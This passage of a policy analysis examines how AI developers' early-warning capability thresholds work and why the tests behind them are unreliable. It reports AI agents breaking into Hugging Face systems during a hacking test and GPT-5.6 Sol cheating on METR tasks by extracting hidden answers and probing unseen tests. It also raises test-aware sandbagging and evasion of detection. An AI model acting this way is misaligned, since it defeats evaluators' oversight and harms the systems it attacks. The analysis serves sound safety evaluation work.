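In July, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, had promised not to launch a model that was reaching a CCL without appropriate safeguards, and said that no model had reached one (Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026)). If the new safeguards were adequate, Argon's release is consistent with that promise whether or not the model had reached a CCL. Google published a separate post on the model's safety, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026),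 13 days after the announcement.

### Precautionary designations at Anthropic and OpenAI

In May 2025, before the Deep Think release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Its staff had tested how much the model helped people trying to acquire a biological weapon, how it performed on virology tasks, and whether it could help someone get past DNA synthesis screening. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports that Anthropic could not rule out help at the ASL-3 level. The company could release the model without first settling whether it reached that level because the safeguards were ready.

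In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI publicly described the safeguards, tests and security controls it was preparing (OpenAI). The next month it made its first High designation, treating ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI began planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels" (OpenAI). In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High in that category. A company that assumes its next model will cross a threshold depends much less on an early warning, and a wrong assumption mostly costs money and inconveniences users.

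### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set off the most disruptive warning of the ten, but the threshold was not the only cause of Astra's delay. Some OpenAI agents had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test in July 2026. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's.

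The warning about Astra came from several days of internal tests. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and limited network access, and let the rest continue (OpenAI).

The finding also led OpenAI to extend its monitoring rule on 7 August from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the responsible teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)). Most of the warning levels described so far leave the response to a review instead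 of making a pause the default.

On 18 August, a significant number of tasks were still on hold, as was OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. It designated Astra as Critical on 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement.

OpenAI published part of its evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, the company built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during this test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer the browser was running on,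 and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account.

These are serious abilities, but OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems, and the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI did not say that Astra had met the alternative condition, which is carrying out a novel attack when given a general goal. The company was probably right not to wait for successful attacks on more systems. Still, the designation was a judgement about the evidence as a whole, even though the threshold is among the more concrete ones in OpenAI's framework.

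OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the warning. It had given no release date when it announced the designation two days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI planned to give defenders wider access later. OpenAI warned users that the new checks might sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

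The safeguards had improved since Sol. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. If refusals were the only safeguard, an attacker would still have a better than even chance of getting past Astra within eight independent attempts. OpenAI also relied on classifiers, account restrictions and monitoring.

It also tested whether the model itself would launch unauthorised attacks. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never tried. This is encouraging, but a model may behave better in a test that resembles a well-known incident than in a situation nobody anticipated.

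The finding of 7 August, which was softer than a Critical label, led OpenAI to pause its large training run. OpenAI then specified adequate safeguards and restarted the run before it applied the Critical label. That label is a hard limit, but it halts development only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so applying it did not require another halt.

### How often did a warning change a release?

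| Model | Warning | Developer's response | Had it crossed the capability threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (by April 2025) | Cyber alert | Safeguards and more frequent tests | No |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | ASL-3 not ruled out | ASL-3 safeguards | Not settled at release |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Treated as High in biology and chemistry | Safeguards for High | Not settled at release |
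| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Cyber and CBRN alerts; CBRN CCL not ruled out | Extra CBRN safeguards and a safety case | No, as decided by November 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Cyber alert | Harder tests; safeguards kept | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Treated as High in cyber | Safeguards for High | Not settled at release |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Cyber alert | Extra tests; safeguards kept | No |
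| Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | Cyber and CBRN alerts | Updated safeguards | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Critical in cyber not ruled out | Work paused, release delayed, cyber functions restricted | Yes, after 25 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September 2026) | Approach to cyber and CBRN CCLs not ruled out | New safeguards; cyber defenders given access first | Left open |

Astra is the only clear case of a delay. Argon's first release was limited to trusted users, and for the other eight models the documented response was more testing, stronger safeguards or both.

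These counts may understate how often warnings stop a release. Developers usually publish a model card when they release a model, so if an alert stopped a release for good, the model might never get a card and outsiders might not hear of it. The counts also don't measure how quickly companies responded. Google DeepMind did not date its alerts, so outsiders can't work out how long it took to respond. OpenAI dated each step for Astra, and a regulator would need the same dates from every company to judge whether warning levels give companies enough time.

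### Were any of the warnings false?

Google DeepMind eventually decided that Deep Think had not reached the CBRN threshold, so the concern that it might have was a false alarm. It is harder to judge whether the alert was also a false alarm, because it meant only that a model might reach the CCL before the next assessment. According to the company, neither Gemini 3 Pro nor Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it.

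The cyber alert is more doubtful, because it was still active in August 2026, more than a year after it began, and the company had found every model in between to be below the CCL. An alert set "marginally earlier" than a threshold should not last that long while models are improving quickly. The safety buffer may have been much wider than intended, in which case the alert came too early. Or the CCL may have become harder to reach when the company replaced the tenfold cut in the cost of attacks with a definition based on severe harm. In that case, the alert may have been accurate for the old threshold.

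The early warning seems to have placed only a modest burden on Google DeepMind, which ran more tests and kept safeguards that it would probably have needed later anyway. However, its staff may get used to a warning that is always in effect.

### Is precautionary designation caution or avoidance?

Precautionary designation is useful because it lets a company apply safeguards before it knows whether a model needs them. Google DeepMind did not determine what Deep Think could do until November. Without a precautionary option, it would have had to hold the model back for months or release it without the extra safeguards. OpenAI tightened its controls for Astra 25 days before it was sure they were necessary, and later tests confirmed that they were.

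The less flattering reading is that a company can use "cannot rule out" to avoid ever deciding whether a model reached the threshold. Once the safeguards are in place, it has little commercial reason to pay for slow, expensive studies whose answer might be embarrassing. In September 2026 OpenAI still described its February model as one it had "treated as High". Without a finding, outsiders cannot check whether the threshold was in the right place or whether the tests gave enough warning. The company also learns less about how to set the next warning level.

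In a related complaint, thezvi says companies everywhere are moving towards "holistic" assessments, in which staff run many tests and then decide how the results look. He thinks this works if a company has a strong safety culture and fails completely if its leaders only want to appear safe. He found the three companies' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complained that none of them would commit to anything.

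Both readings fit some of the cases. For Deep Think, Google DeepMind applied the protections the CCL would have required and later published its finding, so the delay probably did little harm. Avoiding a finding would matter more at a threshold like Critical, where a firm finding can require a halt but an uncertain one may not. A company could remove much of the suspicion by applying the threshold's full requirements while it is unsure and announcing a deadline for publishing a finding.

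## Why are the measures behind the indicators unstable?

Companies write that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability partly because their tests are inconclusive. The same model can score differently when testers choose different tasks, grade the same attempts by another rule, correct a mistake or give the model better software. Some of these problems trigger a warning too early and others too late, and a wider safety buffer compensates for only some of them.

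The best-documented example is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and has itself reported many of its weaknesses.

### How a time horizon works

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Experienced professionals attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

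P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon (the value of t at which its predicted chance of success is 50 percent), and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours for 50 percent success, but its figures imply about 70 minutes for 80 percent. A company worried about hackers who can easily retry should use the longer figure, while one worried about models taking over its engineers' work may care more about the shorter one.

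Suppose a developer bases its warning level on the time horizon and considers a model dangerous at 200 hours, or five working weeks. Horizons double every four months, the developer tests every three months, and its safeguards take two months to prepare. The horizon could therefore grow by a factor of about 2.4 in the five months between a test and the point when safeguards prompted by the next test are ready. METR's 95 percent confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, so allowing for a 5 percent chance of an unluckily low reading means lowering the warning level by another factor of about 1.8. Dividing 200 hours by both factors gives a warning level of about 47 hours, before any allowance for the elicitation gap.

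### Too few tasks, and disputed marks

METR has only about 230 tasks to cover everything from one second of work to more than 20 hours, so its time horizon estimates depend heavily on which kinds of task are common at a given length. Leaving out the roughly 15 percent of tasks that are public lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. METR suspects that the drop only reflects how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. Leaked answers could also explain it, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

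Sampling error of this kind can make a warning early or late. A wider buffer fixes this if the developer knows how large the error is, but the buffer may have to be much wider. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. An interval that wide would lower the warning level in the example from 47 hours to about 20.

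Disagreement about how to mark an attempt is harder to allow for. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

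| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval | Above the 47-hour warning level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

The highest of the three figures is about 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

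Scoring a cheated task as a failure delays the warning if the model could have solved the task honestly, while scoring it as a success triggers the warning too early if the model could not have done so. The right rule probably depends on the risk being tested. A model that steals an answer has not shown that it can do AI research, but it may well have shown that it can hack. This is roughly why Google DeepMind's experts gave Gemini 3 Pro credit for shortcuts in its cyber tests.

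A buffer wide enough to cover all three readings would be useless because it would put the warning level in the example at about 3.5 hours, and according to Lee, GPT-5 could already do three-hour tasks in August 2025.

To reach a conclusion about Sol, METR relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That judgement was sensible, but a trend is least informative about models that depart from it, which are the models that early warnings are most needed for.

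### Running out of hard tasks

A test is *saturated* when the best models can do nearly everything in it. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. No task takes more than 30 hours, so none is as long as the 47-hour warning level in the example. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

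Time-horizon estimates can become counterintuitive near the edge of a task suite. In one check, METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. This lowered the model's estimated time horizon from twelve hours to nine. The original failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, so it crossed 50 percent at a longer task length. More long tasks would have constrained the curve at the other end.

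Most of the alternative curves that METR tried for recent models also gave lower horizons, so saturation may have made its published figures too high, and a warning based on them would then come too early. With a test scored in percent, the problem is instead that every new model triggers the warning once they all score near the maximum.

A wider buffer can help with saturation only once. The developer in the example could lower its warning level to 16 hours, which METR's suite can still measure, but the warning would then come about six months earlier. After models pass that level, the suite would need harder tasks to measure how much closer they have come to 200 hours.

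METR added some tasks in November. The full title of the 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that time horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months.

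Longer tasks bring back the older problem of determining how long a task takes a human. When METR has no successful human attempt to time, a researcher estimates the length. In its March analysis, METR estimated that 80 percent of these estimates were within a factor of four of the true value. Because the estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which again raises horizons and makes warnings come early. METR's rough correction for this noise cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40 percent, though METR could not rule out that the noise had no effect.

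Other corrections raise horizons instead. METR averages only the successful human attempts, and *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, although ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people.

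### Corrections to the test itself

Early in 2026 METR found that a penalty in its fitting procedure made every curve slightly too shallow, which lengthened the 50 percent horizon for strong models. Fixing this in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, or a little over a month of progress at a four-month doubling time. A warning based on the old figures would have come slightly early, and an ordinary buffer would easily have covered the error.

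Changes to the suite can matter more because they alter the measured speed of progress. When METR moved to the larger suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth in horizons from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold. A developer that had set its warning level from the old estimate would have needed to lower it by about a fifth to avoid late warnings.

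Successive doublings of a model's time horizon may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for a model rises evenly with each doubling of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A forecast based on the years when models were progressing through the easier range would overestimate how fast their time horizons grow afterwards and give warnings too early.

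Errors in an answer key tend to delay a warning. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI issued a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems. FrontierMath does not test dangerous capabilities, but a test that does could have the same fault. If all of those errors had made the official answers wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58 percent and never reached a warning level of 60 percent. A lower warning level would have helped, but the developer would have had no reason to choose one until somebody checked the answers.

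### The software around the model

Most modern tests run the model inside a *harness*, software that gives it the task, runs its tools and manages its memory. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores on the same day for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments that people can solve completely. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

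The foundation rightly treats the lower score as the fair comparison between companies, since every model gets the same help. The higher score is more relevant to a safety warning, because customers and attackers will use whatever software works best. The difference between the scores is an elicitation gap of 37 points. The earlier invented biology example allowed 5 points for this gap, and allowing 37 instead would lower its warning level from 38 to about 6.

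A poor harness therefore makes warnings late. A wider buffer fixes this if the gap is stable, but the gap can differ between models, so last year's figure may be wrong for a new model. METR tries to reduce the problem by using a small practice set to choose a harness for each model before it runs the full test. Even then, the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, and METR's experience with Sol shows how much cheating can change the result.

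### From a test score to real harm

All these faults concern the score. Even a perfectly measured score may be a poor guide to what people can do with the model.

In 2025 researchers ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and some without. About four people with AI help completed the whole series (5.2 percent), compared with about five without it (6.6 percent). This is weak evidence that the warnings Anthropic and OpenAI acted on in mid-2025 were early. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate, and newer models are considerably stronger than those tested.

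When a test is easier than the real task, the warning already triggers too early, and widening the buffer makes it trigger even earlier. A developer would do better to use a harder test or to directly measure people using the model.

Such direct measurements now exist for AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded at 46 percent of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. If a horizon of a working week on METR's suite carried over to this work, agents should succeed at well over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run models.

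Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do at work, because their designers favour tasks that a computer can mark. METR's newer tests partly support his argument. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. But OpenAI's success rate on the four-to-eight-hour tasks was only 13 percent in March, so a warning that looks premature on this evidence may not look so for long. Naam's argument also applies less to hacking, where an attack either works or fails and a test can resemble the real thing fairly closely.

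In September, METR (2026) used five tasks to judge whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. METR noted that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

A model that recognises a test can make its results useless as a measure of its capabilities or usual behaviour. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, which also reasoned about METR's test environment. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, or deliberately underperforms, a warning may come late or not at all. A fixed buffer can't solve this problem, because a model that deliberately underperforms can score as low as it needs to in order to stay below any warning level.

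This also makes good results harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's cheating and concealment were so obvious, because OpenAI had caught the behaviour and shared the incidents. It warned it could become *more* concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. The same doubt applies to Astra's clean record in OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, because Astra may have recognised that it was in a simulation. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot settle such a question, because the evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

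## How can a decision be anchored to a measure that keeps moving?

METR got much of that access at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research, a question directly relevant to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold compares how fast models are improving now with how fast they improved before, so an error in the recent scores, the old scores or the starting date can change the result.

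### Anthropic's AI research threshold

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in July 2026, includes a threshold for AI that automates research in fields where sudden progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. It considers the threshold met if it determines that either of two conditions holds.

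One condition is that Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, models that could replace them for $5 billion would presumably count. This condition is fairly easy to understand, but it would be a late warning, because models that did 95 percent of the research would not meet it.

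The other condition is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over an extended period (at least three model generations) without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computation, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to even faster progress if it continued.

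In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computation and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. If computation still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3). On these figures, the rate of algorithmic progress would have to triple for overall progress to double.

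The baseline is the fastest earlier period, so a recovery from a slowdown does not count as an acceleration. The three-generation minimum keeps one exceptional model from setting the baseline. But the minimum applies only to the earlier progress, and the policy does not specify how long the doubled rate must last. OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement, by contrast, requires the speedup to last several months.

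The July revision also clarified that the threshold is not crossed when AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown in other sources of progress. Suppose an index of AI capabilities used to rise by 15 points a year. Progress from other sources then slows to 8 points, and AI contributes another 7. AI has almost doubled the rate compared with a world without it, but the total is still 15. Anthropic would not treat this as a crossing, because the trend might continue at the same pace. It wants the threshold to capture the start of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing rate, and concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

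Crossing the threshold does not automatically halt development. An outside reviewer must examine the full risk report on a model over the threshold if Anthropic has redacted important information from the public version. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It does not promise a delay if it lacks a clear lead and at least one competitor lacks strong safety measures.

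### Applying the threshold in 2026

At the start of 2026, Anthropic was using an earlier threshold, AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

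Anthropic also published a *sabotage risk report*, which analyzes whether the model might deliberately undermine the work it was given. The company had promised to write one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This was a sensible way to deal with a poor measure, because the company did much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required without first having to settle whether the model had crossed it.

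Anthropic replaced the threshold two weeks later. In April, it clarified that "doubling" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, recounts that Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the new threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, found that Anthropic expressed less conviction in this part of the report than before, because its best task-based tests had saturated.

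Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The policy compares present progress with past progress, so this doesn't quite answer its question. If AI made progress 1.6 times as fast and other improvements added the rest, the overall rate could double, and automation could still account for much of the increase.

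In September Anthropic published a different measure, the share of its AI research that Claude "leads". According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that share rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" means AL4, where a model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3 it does large parts of the task under close direction. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

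A share of the work is hard to convert into a speed. If the 26 percent were a share of working time, and AI finished that part instantly without affecting anything else, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger because AI also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller because people still have to supervise and wait for experiments to run.

In November, METR measured speed more directly, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Its main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had reported a speedup of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher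 because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The card for Opus 5.5 had reported a speedup of 1.5 or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) describes how much the result depends on the method.

| Estimate of the speedup | Value | Is it at least 2? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | Not settled |
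| Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | No |
| METR, including unreleased models | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Not settled |
| METR, across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 | Depends on the method |
| METR, with other companies' models added | 1.4 | No |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) | Not settled |

The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 exposes an ambiguity in the policy, which doesn't specify whether the pace of "AI progress" means Anthropic's pace or the whole industry's. Anthropic's models are probably the better guide to whether its research is self-reinforcing. But if the concern is how much time society has to prepare, the industry's pace may matter more.

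METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and it tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. By that figure, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one, compared with 1.9 times in the main estimate. The policy requires only a plausible and substantial contribution from AI, so that part of the acceleration condition seems to be met.

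The replacement condition was not met. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training.

METR also reviewed the August risk report, which covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, is quoted by thezvi as saying that it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

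Her reading is reasonable, but other readings also fit the measurements. The main estimate is slightly below 2, and its interval extends well to either side. METR's baseline ran from March 2024 to October 2025, and Infobae reports that METR acknowledged progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. If an earlier extended period was faster, the policy requires a comparison with that period instead, and the ratio would fall. On the other hand, Anthropic needs only to "expect" a doubling, and successive estimates were rising.

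### Why a doubling has to last

A short burst of progress is hard to tell apart from measurement error. Take an index that normally rises 15 points a year, and suppose that each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. An analyst takes six evenly spaced readings and fits a straight line to them. The slope of the line is the estimated rate of progress, and its standard error is:

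SE = s / √Σ(t − t̄)²

Here s is the error in one reading, t is the time of each reading in years, and t̄ is the average of those times. Suppose s is 2 points and the analyst takes six evenly spaced readings over six months, from 0 to 0.5 years. The squared distances from the average time add up to 0.175, so the standard error is 2/√0.175, or about 4.8 points a year. If the analyst takes the six readings over three months instead, the distances halve and the standard error doubles to about 9.6 points a year.

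Suppose the estimated rate is 30 points a year, twice the normal rate of 15. With six months of readings, the 95 percent interval runs from about 21 to 39, which excludes 15. With three months, it runs from 11 to 49, which includes 15, so progress may not have sped up at all. If the true rate were still 15, chance alone would produce an estimate of 30 or more in about one in 1,200 six-month periods, but in one in 17 three-month periods. An analyst who checked every quarter would therefore see a false doubling about every four years.

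Taking readings more often improves a trend estimate much less than taking them over a longer period. An analyst would need about 32 readings in three months to match the precision of six readings in six months, and the errors in those readings would have to be independent. The errors in 32 tests of one model would not be independent if the tests shared a faulty answer key.

Even perfect readings can mislead over a short period. Suppose progress is steady at 15 points a year, except that a new training method adds 6 points at once halfway through the six months. The fitted line would rise by about 30 points a year because of a single jump worth less than five months of normal progress. Over two years of evenly spaced readings, the same jump would raise the estimate only to about 19.

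As thezvi notes, someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend, because they stayed on the steeper trend line.

Chance also affects the baseline. If progress had always been 15 points a year and Anthropic had measured three separate years with six readings each, the fastest year would appear to show about 17 points on average. Doubling would then require 34 points a year instead of 30. Using the fastest earlier period as the baseline therefore reduces false alarms but makes a late warning more likely.

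### Several indicators and a range of values

A developer can rely less on any one test by reading several indicators together. Suppose each of three indicators gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time and detects a real acceleration 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and the developer acts when at least two agree, false alarms fall to about 3 percent and detection rises to about 90 percent. If all three use the same benchmarks, they may fail together, and most of the benefit disappears.

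Even indexes built for the same purpose can disagree. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and multi-step tasks, while high scores on Epoch's depend more on mathematics. He would give Anthropic's index the most weight because those skills matter more for a feedback loop in AI research. This is a good reason, but it is most convincing if the developer commits to it before seeing the results. A company that chooses among indicators afterwards has the same freedom Norman Lamont had with his monetary ranges.

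Some indicators deserve very little weight. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR considered this very weak evidence because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

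An earlier staff survey had produced a figure of four for the productivity multiplier. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence estimate of about 1.55 for a related quantity, roughly how much faster employees would have to work without AI to achieve the same results.

The share of research that Claude leads could also mislead, even if nobody intended it to. If an index counted every task equally and AI led 10 of 100 tasks, adding 22 small AI-led tasks that would otherwise not have been done would raise the share from 10 to 26 percent. Anthropic based its measurement on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company has acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk.

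Reporting a range instead of one number avoids false precision, but the developer still has to decide which end of the range triggers action. If the threshold is 2, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would require action under a rule that uses the top of the range, but not under one that uses the bottom. A rule that uses the top also gives the developer a reason to fund better measurements, which might narrow the range, while under a rule that uses the bottom, poor measurements help the developer put off acting.

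Acting on the top of a range works only with enough data. In the earlier example, if progress remained at 15 points a year, the top of the 95 percent interval would still reach 30 points a year in about 12 percent of six-month checks. With three-month checks, it would reach 30 about 65 percent of the time, which would make the alarm nearly useless.

### Persistence and the burden of proof

Under a *persistence rule*, a change counts only if it lasts for a set time or number of models. This filters out random errors and single jumps, but it also delays the response. If progress doubles from 15 points a year to 30 and the developer waits six months to confirm it, the index rises by 15 points during the wait, as much as it used to in a full year.

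A developer can limit the delay by keeping its first response small, as with other soft warnings. It could begin extra testing and security planning after a high three-month estimate, and apply the full requirements after a high six-month estimate. Anthropic's policy raises the possibility of earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards, but does not set any for AI research.

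A developer can also game a persistence rule by choosing which models to count. If only released models count, keeping a strong model in-house delays the warning, even though that model may already be speeding up research. The delay may not be deliberate, since companies often have good reasons to hold models back, including safety. A better rule would include internal models and date them from the end of training.

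The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a capability threshold, so if the company could not tell whether the model was far enough away, it had failed to make that case. Under the July 2026 policy, the research threshold is met if Anthropic "determines" that it is, so inconclusive evidence leaves it unmet. The standard is lower only for the role of automation, which needs only to be plausible.

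In the 2026 case, Anthropic did not believe its July models had crossed the threshold, while METR found it plausible that they had. Both views can be correct. The outcome could depend on whether Anthropic had to establish a crossing or rule one out. METR's finding would not be enough to establish a crossing, but it would probably prevent Anthropic from ruling one out.

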